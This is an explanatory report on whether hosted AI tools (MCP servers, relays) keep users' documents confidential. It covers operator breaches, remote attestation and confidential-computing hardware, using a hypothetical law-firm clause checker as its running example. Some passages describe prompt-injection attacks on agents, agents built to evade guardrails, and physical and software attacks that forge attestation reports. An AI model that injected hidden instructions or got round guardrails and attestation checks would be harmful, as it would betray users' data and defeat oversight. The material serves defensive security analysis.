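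But the responses came from at most 20 services, and a service's responses aren't independent if its operator has decided to behave honestly. If each service is either honest or not, the relevant sample is 20, and finding no dishonest services among 20 chosen at random would only put the rate below about 14%. Wu and colleagues' sample was not random, and they caution that their limit depends on the responses being independent. Their result is also consistent with the nine malicious routers out of 428, because at that rate a sample of 20 would contain none about two times in three. The samples also differ, since Wu and colleagues chose services with English interfaces that accept credit cards or PayPal.

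The researchers found that four relays returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text by which models are billed) than the official service did for identical requests. These relays might have added hidden instructions to the requests, or they might count tokens differently. The researchers couldn't tell which, because both the token count and the account balance come from the relay.

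The results also changed quickly. Wu and colleagues compared the relays' answers to factual questions with those of the official models, flagged relays that differed, and repeated the comparison 11 to 18 days later. Of the 35 relay-model pairs they retested, seven had gained or lost a flag. Some of these changes are probably noise around the threshold, but they suggest that a single test isn't enough.

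They explicitly place stored conversations and misused credentials outside the scope of their measurements, since a relay can store everything it receives and still return correct answers. (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, a 2026 paper, proposes to deal with routers by running them inside protected hardware.)

### Breaches that came to light

Breaches reveal things that probes can't, because someone has to examine the inside of the server and sometimes publish the findings. Mittwald, a German web host, ran an MCP server that let customers connect AI assistants to mStudio, the control panel for their websites. It published a report on the server's breach on 7 November 2026. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) gives the timeline in English.

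An attacker first tested a flaw in Mittwald's MCP server on 21 October. From 23 October he used the platform like a regular customer, which the company regards as deliberate camouflage, and on 27 October he exploited the flaw. Mittwald noticed unusual behavior in one of its systems on 4 November, eight days after the exploit, and switched the MCP server off. Its investigation found 56 compromised customer projects.

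The attacker had read session tokens, which prove to a service that a user has already logged in. With a customer's token, he could enter mStudio with all of that customer's rights, including access to all their projects. No passwords leaked, but an attacker with a session token doesn't need one. Two-factor authentication doesn't stop him either, because the customer has already completed it.

Customers had little chance of noticing the theft, which took place on Mittwald's server, but they might have noticed what came after it. According to KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026), Mittwald later told customers who had used the server that they should check their projects for keys and remote-login users they hadn't created. A customer who happened to check in late October could perhaps have found a trace. Otherwise, affected customers learned of the breach from Mittwald by email.

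They also depend on Mittwald for the details. The company tells affected customers individually whether the attacker retrieved their files, databases or mailboxes. Martin (2026) reported in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that it was unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP software. Mittwald still had not explained the flaw by 13 November, when KIberblick described a second attack, this time through the company's website, and the MCP server was still offline. Mittwald does seem to have been fairly open, publishing a dated account within three days of noticing the incident, but customers of a less open operator might have learned nothing.

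In other cases the weak point was the company that hosts the tools. *From Path Traversal to Supply Chain Compromise* describes a configuration error that Gaetan Ferry of the security firm GitGuardian found at a popular hosting service for MCP servers. The error could have given an attacker access to more than 3,000 hosted servers and to their customers' keys and other secrets. The service fixed it quickly after GitGuardian reported it. An ordinary user of one of those tools would have had no reason to suspect a problem, and may never have heard of the hosting service.

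The hosting platform Zeabur fared worse. Löw (2026) reported in *Zeabur stellt Betrieb nach zwei Datenlecks ein* on 23 October that attackers had read 3.2 million environment variables and data from 321,810 accounts, and that Zeabur is closing down after two leaks. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and developers often keep passwords and access keys in them. The attackers' credentials dated from August, so the weakness may have existed for about two months before the news became public. If the clause checker had run on such a platform, its operator could have handled every draft with care and still had the keys to its storage stolen. The law firm would have had to wait for the operator to tell it.

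Someone else can also take control of a hosted tool. CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency team, circulated a report on AgreeTo, an add-in for Microsoft's email program Outlook. Office add-ins of this kind are web addresses whose content comes from the developer's server. After AgreeTo's developer abandoned the project, someone hijacked the add-in and turned it into a fake login page that stole more than 4,000 Microsoft account credentials. Users did not have to install anything new. A careful user might have suspected the login request, but only after the hijacking.

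These cases mostly involve intruders, probably more because of how breaches come to light than because of how operators behave. Intruders tend to set off alarms, and an operator that discovers one has legal and commercial reasons to tell its customers. But an operator that sells its customers' drafts won't report itself, so the small number of known cases of operator misconduct is weak evidence that such misconduct is rare.

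There is at least one case of a tool's own developer taking users' data, and it involves a program that users downloaded. A package called postmark-mcp let agents send email. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates its upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September. In that version the developer had added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The security firm Koi noticed a suspicious change in the package's behavior, and its findings were public by 1 October. (Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* has the copying go on for months, but ThaiCERT's dates allow only about two weeks.)

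Koi caught the copying because it could examine the program, and in principle users could have done the same. If the developer had offered the tool as a hosted service, each user would have seen only a message that the email had been sent.

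## Remote attestation: what a signed statement about running code proves

Users of a hosted tool can't examine its program, as users of postmark-mcp could, so they must trust what the operator tells them is running. Remote attestation lets them rely instead on a statement signed by the processor.

Remote attestation lets a distant party check which program is running on a machine. It depends on protected hardware, often called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a processor feature that shields running code and data from the rest of the machine. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and settings loaded at launch. Changing a single character of the program changes the hash. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement, which the distant party can then check. The clause checker's operator would still own the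 machine, but the law firm's client could tell if the operator swapped the program.

### The exchange before the client sends the draft

WhatsApp's optional AI features, such as message summaries, already work this way. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that Meta last updated in October 2026, describes how the app checks a server before sending it any messages. The same exchange would work for the clause checker:

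1. When the server starts, a small security processor inside the main chip hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system and its startup settings. The software measured in this way then checks the hashes of whatever it loads next, up to the clause checker itself.
2. The firm's client opens a connection and sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
3. Software inside the protected hardware creates a new pair of keys for this connection and asks the security processor for a report. The security processor signs the report with a key that is unique to the chip.
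4. The client checks the report.
5. If every check passes, the client sends the draft, encrypted so that only the holder of the connection's private key can read it.

In simplified form, the report is

report = Sign_K(m, v, H(pk), H(n))

where K is the chip's signing key, m the measurement, v the firmware versions, pk the public key of the connection, n the nonce, and H a hash function. (In WhatsApp's version the nonce is part of a larger bundle of evidence, and the report contains the bundle's hash.) Each of the client's checks blocks a different trick.

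| What the client checks | What the operator could do if the client skipped it |
|---|---|
| The certificates for K lead to the manufacturer's root key, and the manufacturer has revoked none of them | Sign a report with a homemade key |
| The firmware versions meet a minimum | Use old firmware with a known hole |
| Debug mode is off | Read the program's memory with a debugger |
| The nonce is the one the client just sent | Replay an old report |
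| The hash of pk matches the key that the connection uses | Pass on another machine's report and read the draft on its own |
| The measurement is one the client expects | Run any program it likes |

The check on pk matters because anyone can copy a report. Without the check, an operator could run the attested program on one machine to produce reports and receive the drafts on another. The check also requires the encrypted connection to end inside the protected hardware. Many web services decrypt traffic earlier, at a load balancer, which would expose the draft before it reached the attested program. Since the July revision of MCP lets any of the operator's machines answer a request, the client has to repeat the exchange whenever it connects to a different one.

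Skilled engineers get these checks wrong. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the WhatsApp system before launch, and its summary, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), reports 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. One was that the attestation report included no nonce. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an attacker who broke into one protected machine once could have saved its report and keys, then run a fake server that users' phones would trust indefinitely. Another issue was that the system accepted the version number supplied by the firmware without checking it against AMD's certificate for the signing key, which contains the true version. Compromised old firmware could therefore have passed as new.

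Meta fixed both problems. Before launch, it fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*, which examined a system for running software in Intel's protected hardware, also reported verification code that did not check for revoked certificates or fully check debug mode.

### From a valid signature to a safe draft

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes that public agencies use attestation to show which AI model scored a grant application. The attestation would show that the declared model and scoring rules processed the unaltered application, but not that the score was fair.

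Confidentiality has a similar gap. Assuming that the hardware works and nobody has forged the report, the firm's client knows that a genuine processor launched software with measurement m, and that this software created the key for the connection. The firm wants to conclude that its draft won't leak. For that it needs six more premises:

1. Someone competent has read the source code.
2. That source code yields measurement m.
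3. The code opens no outward channel through which the draft could leave.
4. It loads no later code or settings that could open one.
5. If the operator changes the code, someone notices.
6. No unattested back end receives the draft.

The signature supplies none of these, though there are known ways to support each.

**Reading the code.** Few law firms could review a server's source code. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a few skilled people could do it and publish verified measurements for everyone else. The firm then relies on those people's competence as well as their honesty. The WhatsApp system had at least two outside reviews, the second by NCC Group (2025), but a small operator may not be able to pay for one.

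An operator may also want to keep its code secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running an auditing program on the source inside protected hardware and tying the findings to a hash of that source. Outsiders could then check that the audit took place, but they would still depend on the auditing program to look for the right things. A program that searches for known bugs may well miss a deliberate leak.

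A reviewer reads source code, but the processor measures the finished program. To connect the two, someone has to build the program from the source and get exactly the same bytes, which is called a reproducible build. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 deployments of protected hardware, taken from a public list of open-source projects and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. They found that 88 lacked source code, a reference measurement, or both. They tried to rebuild the other 27, and reproduced seven measurements from public documentation and three more with the developers' help. About 91% of the deployments were therefore not reproducible.

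Builds often failed to reproduce for mundane reasons. One Microsoft project was reproducible only when the researchers used the same folder name as Microsoft's build system. Two others generated a new certificate during every build, which changed the measurement each time. Tools designed for repeatable builds seem to help. Among non-academic projects, three of the seven that used such tools were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no specified build system. But developers may not see the need. Of the 12 developers Wilde and colleagues interviewed, ten said they neither prioritized nor considered reproducibility during development.

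*Kettle* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to run the build itself inside protected hardware that signs a record of the source code and the resulting program. A user checks the signature instead of rebuilding the program, but has to trust the hardware for the build as well. Kettle's own releases are reproducible, so people can at least rebuild Kettle itself.

Only the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layer, because the processor's microcode and security firmware are closed source. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) argues that this is tolerable, since the user already trusts the maker to sign the attestation. The layer is also the same for every customer, so the clause checker's operator could not use it to single out one law firm.

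**Outward channels.** A reviewer who has the right source can look for network connections, log entries and crash reports. Logging is a likely place for an accidental leak, and the WhatsApp system allows log messages out of the protected hardware only if they match approved patterns. Covert channels are much harder to rule out by reading code, as Lampson found. Some designs also attest which connections a program may open, so the client can check these along with the code.

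**Later code and settings.** The measurement covers what the hardware or the measured software hashed, and a program can change its behavior after that. Trail of Bits found that the WhatsApp servers read a settings file after the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have added a line that loaded extra code, and that code could have copied every message to another server while the attestation still passed. Meta responded by restricting what the settings may contain. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP, describes the same weakness in ordinary hosted tools, such as a server that fetches its main code from an outside network each time it starts.

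Meta says it loads no code privately, but it keeps its models and system prompts (the standing instructions to the model) secret. It logs their hashes, so outsiders can see that a prompt has changed but cannot read it. The secrecy matters if the model can send anything out, because the prompt influences what it sends.

The safest policy is for a client to accept a single measurement and refuse all others, but each security fix then disables the tool until someone has reviewed the new version. Updates can be frequent; Meta releases a new base image for its servers every week.

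The usual compromise is a public log of releases. Meta submits the hash of each release to a log that Cloudflare runs, and Cloudflare signs it. The app rejects any server whose software lacks that signature, so Meta can't quietly give one user a special version. Releases expire after weeks or months depending on their type, and a list of withdrawn releases comes out every three hours.

Logging a change makes it visible but doesn't make it safe. If the clause checker's operator logged a leaking version on Monday, the client would accept it that day, but a reviewer might not find the leak until Friday. Meta sometimes withholds a release from researchers, typically for up to about 90 days, when the release contains another company's undisclosed security fix. Meta's log is a simple list that a third party, Cloudflare, maintains. It lacks the tree of linked hashes that would let anyone detect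 a rewritten entry, so users have to trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly.

**Back ends.** The attested program may pass the draft to a database or a language model on another machine. The first machine's attestation doesn't cover the code that receives the draft. In the WhatsApp system, the server that coordinates a request requires the same kind of attestation from the servers that run the models, which works because Meta runs them all. An operator that rents its language model from another company can do the same only if that company offers attestation.

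### Attested code that forwards the draft

Suppose the clause checker's operator publishes its source code, and the heart of the program is this:

```
def check_clauses(matter, document, question):
    prompt = INSTRUCTIONS + question + document
    reply  = post("https://api.lexmodel.example/v1", prompt)
    return list_risky_clauses(reply)
```

The build is reproducible. A volunteer rebuilds the program, gets the same measurement as the operator, and posts it. The operator enters the release in a public log. The law firm adds the measurement to its client software's list of expected values.

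A lawyer then asks about the Halden merger. The client sends its nonce and receives a report. The certificates lead to the chip maker, the firmware is current, debug mode is off, the nonce and the key match, and the measurement is on the list. The client sends the 90-page draft, and the third line of the program forwards it to LexModel, an invented company that sells access to a language model. LexModel uses an ordinary server, so its staff can read and keep whatever arrives.

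The attestation was accurate. The program ran exactly as written, and anyone who read those four lines could have predicted the result. But the client only compared two hashes, and a hash doesn't show whether a program forwards documents. The volunteer had confirmed that the source matched the measurement, without judging what the source does. To protect the firm, its list would have to contain only programs that a reviewer had found to keep documents inside.

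WhatsApp has a milder version of this by design. When a user's question needs recent information, the model inside the protected hardware writes a search query and sends it in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta discloses this, limits each query to 100 characters and each question to five queries, and doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries. Users can read each query afterwards or turn the feature off.

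Those limits would keep almost all of a merger agreement inside, but they would not keep the deal's existence secret, since "Halden Freight Orrin Cold Storage merger antitrust review" is only 57 characters long.

An attested program may still send reports to its own operator. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service that delivers an investigation report to the provider from inside protected hardware, after declaring the report's text in a signed record. In the test, the user and the provider retrieved identical reports. A user of such a service at least learns what information left the hardware and why.

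The computing version of the clause checker is the easiest of the three to attest usefully, because it can work in memory and then discard the draft. The storing version also needs proof that only measured code can decrypt the stored copy. The forwarding version needs an attestation from every subsequent company that receives the draft.

### Attestation for MCP tools

At least one MCP server supports hardware attestation. Archestra's catalog page *attestable-mcp-server* describes a CoBrowser project that runs on Intel's protected hardware. The server puts the signed report inside the certificate it presents when a client connects, so the client can check the code before sending anything. Anyone can rebuild the server, with or without the special hardware, and compare the values. The project's to-do list still includes a client that demonstrates the check. The project is best seen as a demonstration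 that attestation fits into MCP's ordinary encrypted connections.

A second project attests a guardrail, which is software that checks an agent's actions and answers. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a developer can claim to run a guardrail without running it. In the proposed system, the hardware measures an open-source program that contains the guardrail, and the developer's private agent then loads inside that program. Each answer comes with a signed report covering the measurement and a hash of the question and answer.

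The researchers ran the system on Amazon's protected hardware and tried to cheat it. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the report in 100, and the answer in another 100. Verification caught every change. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took five. The guardrail and the agent ran 25% to 38% slower than on an ordinary server, and the machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary server.

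Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the result as proof of safety, for several reasons:

- The guardrail makes mistakes. One of the two they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content.
- A malicious developer can study the open-source guardrail and write an agent that gets around it.
- The hardware doesn't measure the agent, which might exploit a flaw in the surrounding program to run commands of its own.
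- The program calls outside services, including the language model, and users must decide for themselves whether to trust those.

By design, the system does not try to hide the user's question from the developer, and this matters more to the law firm than any of these. The clause checker's operator could attach a valid proof to every reply and still keep every draft.

*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) covers what happens after a client connects. An access token shows that the client may use the server, but it doesn't identify the software that will handle the call, and the operator might have replaced that software since the last check. In the paper's design, a verifier checks the software again for each risky call. The client then gets a short-lived permit, called a lease, that names the software, the tool, the allowed inputs and any approved downstream services. A gate on the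 operator's side checks the lease just before the tool runs.

They compared this design with four weaker arrangements in ten scenarios, each repeated ten times. Only the full design blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate task. Checking the software only at connection time left some attacks possible. The main experiments simulated the attestation, so they test the logic of the leases more than any real hardware.

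The design also requires trust in the gate, which the operator or its platform controls. It doesn't cover back ends that the operator fails to declare. It could protect the firm if an intruder replaced the clause checker's software, but Ding and colleagues do not claim that it would stop an operator from bypassing its own gate to get the draft.

### Other things called attestation

Several proposals for MCP use the word for signatures that involve no measurement of running code.

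In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) propose AttestMCP, which gives each server a certificate listing what it may do. Companies that make agent software would issue the certificates after checking, for example, that the applicant owns the server's web domain. Each message would include a code that ties it to the certified server. In tests with 847 attack scenarios, mostly involving hidden instructions to the model, this and some related rules cut the attackers' success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. That is a real gain against impostors and servers that interfere with other servers, but Maloyan and Namiot state that AttestMCP doesn't address a server that has valid credentials and serves malicious content.

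*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) presents mcp-attested, in which a server publishes a short signed document stating its identity and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. Before using the server, the client checks that the signature comes from a key its own organization trusts. The client also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server, which blocked all 27,025 altered tool names that a language model invented to get past it. A server that passes these checks can still misuse what it receives, and Metere leaves that problem to other software.

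Ordinary code signing has the same limit. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signature on a program proves who published those exact bytes, but not what the program does when it runs. In *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), "behavioral attestation" means that the owner of a computing cluster monitors the agents running on it. A law firm could monitor its own agent this way, but not someone else's server.

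| Method | Who vouches | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| AttestMCP | A maker of agent software | Which certified server sent a message, and what it may do |
| mcp-attested | A signer the user's organization trusts | That the signer cleared this server for a class of data |
| Code signing | The publisher | Who released this exact program file |
| Behavioral attestation | The owner of the cluster | Whether agents on that cluster stayed within set limits |
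| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, through its signing keys | Which program the processor launched |

For the clause checker, a signed identity would help the firm avoid a fake server with a similar name. If the firm is worried about the real operator, the signature only confirms that the draft has reached that operator.

### Whether agent clients check

Probably no major agent client checks hardware attestation of tools today, although a vendor could have added such a check without publicizing it. *MCP-38*, from March 2026, notes that MCP has no built-in way for a client to verify that a tool's implementation hasn't changed since its approval. Metere wrote in June that public MCP servers don't publish even the simpler signed documents. ChatGPT's frozen snapshots and the registry that Microsoft recommends cover only tool definitions.

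WhatsApp shows that an ordinary app can make the check, but its task is much easier than an agent client's would be. Meta writes both the app and the server software, so it can build AMD's root key, the minimum firmware versions and Cloudflare's public key into the app. An agent client would need to check unrelated tools on whatever hardware their operators had chosen.

Each kind of protected hardware has its own report format and needs its own verification code. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) notes that one existing verifier already treats Intel's and AMD's virtual-machine protections as four separate platforms, because Microsoft's cloud wraps the reports differently. Each added platform requires more code that must handle data from a possibly hostile server. With TrustMee, the server instead names a small verification program, and the verifier runs it in a sandbox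 (an isolated environment). This approach worked for three Intel and AMD technologies. The verifier still needs a policy for which verification programs to trust.

A client using a shared verifier would still need to know which measurements to expect. For WhatsApp, Meta's release log lists them. For a small operator's clause checker, someone would have to review each release, publish its measurement and state what the program does with a document.

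## Confidential computing: what protected hardware hides, and from whom

Attestation identifies the program that will receive the draft. The same protected hardware can also keep other people on the machine from reading the draft. Confidential computing means processing data inside such hardware so that the machine's owner cannot read it. It protects the law firm from several people who might want the draft, but not from the author of the clause checker's code.

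### How the hardware keeps the owner out

On an ordinary server, the operating system can read the memory of every program it runs. Many rented servers are virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical machine. The software that runs them, called the hypervisor, can also read all of their memory. Anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor can copy the draft while the clause checker works on it.

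Protected hardware prevents this by having the processor encrypt whatever it writes to the memory chips and decrypt it when reading it back. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, which describes a commercial service built this way, explains that the processor generates the keys internally and never releases them. The draft is readable only inside the processor, and a hypervisor that reads the memory gets encrypted data.

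Encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from tampering with memory, so the hardware also controls access. SEV-SNP, AMD's version, keeps a table recording which virtual machine owns each page of memory and who may use it. A security processor inside the chip fills in this table when the server starts. *Mior* (2026), which presents an attack on SEV-SNP, calls this step critical because the later protections depend on it.

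In the server versions of this technology, the processor can decrypt what it reads from memory, but it can't tell whether it is reading the latest contents or an older copy. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that manufacturers gave up some protection against tampering and replay in order to cover more memory. Intel's earlier design for personal computers covered at most 512 megabytes, while the server designs cover up to a terabyte.

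### Enclaves, virtual machines and graphics processors

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, May 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, compares six kinds of protected hardware. Two are Arm designs that are either used mostly in phones and other small devices or still largely experimental. The other four are most likely to matter for a hosted tool.

| Type | Products | What it encloses | What the user has to trust inside it |
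|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Intel SGX | One program, or part of one | That program and its supporting code |
| Confidential virtual machine | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A whole operating system and everything on it | The operating system, its services and the program |
| Confidential graphics processor | NVIDIA H100 and successors | The graphics processor's memory and computation | Its firmware and driver, and the confidential virtual machine that controls it |

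The clause checker's operator could put only the code that reads the draft in an enclave. That keeps the trusted computing base (all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold) small. But enclaves have limited memory, and moving data in and out of them takes time, so they are poorly suited to large programs.

A confidential virtual machine can run an existing server program with little or no change, which makes it more practical than an enclave for most operators. But it has a much larger trusted computing base, because it includes a whole operating system. KeyKOS's guarantee depended on about 50,000 lines of code, while a modern operating system has millions. For both enclaves and confidential virtual machines, the trusted computing base also includes the processor, its closed-source firmware, the manufacturer's signing keys, and the code in the firm's own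 client that checks the attestation.

Language models usually run on graphics processors. If only the main processor is protected, the draft is exposed once the computation moves to the graphics processor. Forough and colleagues cite LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one customer reconstruct another's conversation with a model from data left in shared graphics memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts data moving between the two processors and keeps it in a protected region of the graphics processor's memory.

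Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. The survey reports a loss of 4% to 8% of throughput from earlier tests. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on an NVIDIA H200 and found that confidential mode lengthened the delay between output tokens by 35% to 74%. Every transfer between the two processors requires extra copying and encryption, which slows the work most when the graphics processor is lightly loaded. The slowdown shrank when more requests were sent at once. The added wait for the first token also fell, from 38% to 11%, as inputs got longer. The longest input tested was 1,024 tokens, far shorter than a merger agreement, so the clause checker might slow down less than these figures suggest.

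### The author of the code stays inside

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes protected hardware as separating who runs the chip, who secures it, and who controls the data. Usually, a company runs its own program on a rented server and does not trust the provider. Forough and colleagues likewise identify the main adversary in confidential computing as a malicious infrastructure operator who controls the hypervisor and the physical machine.

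A hosted tool adds a fourth role, the author of the code. The tenant here is the clause checker's operator, not the law firm, so the hardware protects the operator's program from the cloud host. Whether it also protects the firm depends on what that program does with the draft.

| Who might read the draft | On an ordinary server | With the checker inside protected hardware |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud host's staff | Yes | No, if the hardware holds |
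| The operator's server administrators | Yes | No, unless the software inside lets them in |
| An intruder who takes over the host system | Yes | No, if the hardware holds |
| An intruder who exploits a bug in the checker | Yes | Yes |
| The author of the checker's code | Yes | Yes, if the code sends the draft out |
| A model company that the checker calls | Yes | Yes, unless it also uses protected hardware |

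Shutting out the administrators still helps, even though the operator often employs both them and the author. On an ordinary server, an employee with a password can read customers' drafts without leaving any sign the firm could see. Inside protected hardware, the same employee would have to change the code to leak the drafts, which would change the measurement. If the firm's client accepts only reviewed measurements, the theft then requires a public change that a reviewer might catch.

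Administrators can also retain access by accident. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system for running large numbers of programs. Schambach and colleagues note that a Kubernetes administrator can use a routine command to open a session with full rights inside a confidential virtual machine. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the software inside the machine gives the administrator access. In their design, the decryption keys go only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and the operating system can't copy that application's memory. A client that checks only for genuine protected hardware would miss the administrator's access, so somebody also has to check that the measured software doesn't allow it.

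Ordinary confidential computing runs the protected program exactly as written, so the hardware does not restrain the program's author. Research systems such as Ryoan and MICA also try to restrict what the program can do.

### Past the boundary

The survey by Forough and colleagues draws the protected boundary around the agent, including the model, its working memory, its credentials and the checks on its tool calls. External storage and tools remain outside or only partly covered. Once the agent sends data to an outside service, the hardware around the agent no longer protects that data.

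So the law firm could run its own agent in protected hardware and still hand the clause checker's operator a readable draft. The checker needs its own protected hardware, which the client also has to verify. If the checker then calls a language model elsewhere, someone has to verify the hardware running that model too. Forough and colleagues list verifying the whole chain as an open problem, because current hardware lets one party check one machine and there is no established way to combine those checks.

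Even within one service, the draft can leave the protected memory in several ways.

**Disks.** Memory encryption does not cover data on disk. Even if only approved code can decrypt the storing version's files, whoever controls the disk can replace a file with an earlier copy, and many deployments have weak defenses against this. The checker might then compare draft 5 with draft 3 and report the wrong changes, or a document the firm had deleted might reappear.

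**Logs.** NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, part of a deployment guide, recommends switching off the logging of users' data by default. In NVIDIA's scheme, the model provider decides which events the program reports, and the platform operator decides whether to collect them. If these are different companies, one can check the other. The clause checker's operator may fill both roles, in which case a single setting could put the draft into an ordinary log file.

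When the forwarding version sends the draft over the network to another company, the cloud host sees only encrypted traffic, but that company can read the draft, as LexModel could.

Even with protected hardware, the machine's owner still sees which account connected, when, how often, and how much data passed. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* cites an attack that reconstructs text from a model's streamed answer using only the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces. Even without such an attack, an observer might guess that a merger is close if a firm known for acquisitions suddenly sends long documents every night for two weeks.

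### The physical attacks of 2025

In September and October 2025, academic teams published three attacks on protected hardware. All three require physical access to the server to attach a small device, called an interposer, to its memory. The attacker must also control some of the server's software.

| Attack | Products affected | Reported cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
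| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the older DDR4 memory | About $50 | Data from protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key for signing attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and a signing key from inside an AMD virtual machine |

The low prices changed the debate. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts. The figure for Battering RAM comes from The Hacker News (2025). *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives times of under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail.

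The stolen attestation keys are more damaging than stolen data because an attacker can use one to sign a report stating that any program is running safely, and the usual checks will accept it. WireTap used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX for privacy, and obtained the secret from which the network derives its keys. TEE.fail produced a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still verified at Intel's highest trust level. It also ran work on graphics processors without protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation, by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

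Chuang and colleagues could use the key they extracted from a machine they had opened to sign forged reports on any processor. The clause checker's operator would need to attack only one machine, once. The operator could then run, on any machine, a version of the checker that copies its input, until the manufacturer found out and revoked the key.

Intel and AMD both published advisories about TEE.fail. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that both companies said attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model, the set of attacks a product is built to resist. They had said the same about the two earlier attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so affected machines will stay vulnerable until they are retired.

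Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The manufacturers' position is easier to defend for a large data center, where an attacker must get past guards and work on a running server unnoticed. Even there, KU Leuven (2025), the university behind Battering RAM, lists maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for the attack, which it says leaves no trace.

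A fourth physical attack followed in September 2026. For *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that runs at the memory's normal speed and takes minutes to install. It works against SEV-SNP, TDX and the server version of SGX, and on TDX the researchers again forged attestation reports. The device costs under $200, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*.

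### The software attacks of 2026

Several attacks in 2026 needed no physical access. In January, CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) described a flaw in AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 that lets someone with privileged control of the host run their own code inside a confidential virtual machine. Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked, another attack on AMD machines, lets a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestation reports without running anything inside the victim's virtual machine.

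Two more came out in November. Mior, from a team at ETH Zurich, lets an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) read and modify a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its reports. *SKYFALL* recovers data from protected virtual machines using only privileged software on the host.

AMD treats these as flaws to fix. The Hacker News lists security firmware for Mior and processor updates for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. AMD also planned to give server makers further firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Server makers must then pass it on and each machine's operator must install it, so many servers probably still lack the full repair. A client can require a minimum firmware version if the repair changes a version number in the attestation report.

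Intel's hardware has weaknesses of this kind too. TDXRay, a tool that runs on the host, records which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses over time. It doesn't read the contents, but in one case study the pattern was enough to recover an encryption key. AMD examined whether similar techniques affect its own products and, in a document also titled *TDXRay*, places them outside SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD recommends that developers write programs whose memory use doesn't depend on secrets. That is feasible for a short cryptographic routine but much harder for a program that analyzes contracts.

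### When the operator owns the machine

All these attacks require something that a server's owner has and a tenant lacks. Therefore, even with the same clause checker and the same measurement, the law firm's protection depends on who owns the machine.

| | The operator rents from a cloud host | The operator owns the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the memory chips | The cloud host's staff | The operator |
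| Who controls the hypervisor and BIOS | The cloud host | The operator |
| Who decides when to install firmware fixes | The cloud host | The operator |

If the operator rents the machine, an attack on the draft needs help from the cloud host, which has a reputation to protect and probably no interest in one merger. If the operator owns the machine, the party the firm is worried about can carry out the physical attacks that manufacturers exclude from what their hardware protects against. The operator has no guards to get past and can take as long as it likes. Spending a thousand dollars on equipment wouldn't deter it either, when the draft reveals a $412 million purchase.

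Attestation doesn't show which of these two situations applies, because an identical report can come from a guarded data center or a basement. Chuang and colleagues found that many blockchain projects accept any machine with a valid report, including machines that belong to the participants they distrust, even though manufacturers design server hardware for data centers whose owners provide physical security.

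If ten independent operators run the same calculation, one honest operator can expose a wrong result. But each additional machine that holds a secret is another place it can leak from, as the Ritual engineer's essay points out. The July revision of MCP lets any of an operator's servers answer a call, so one compromised server could be enough to leak a secret.

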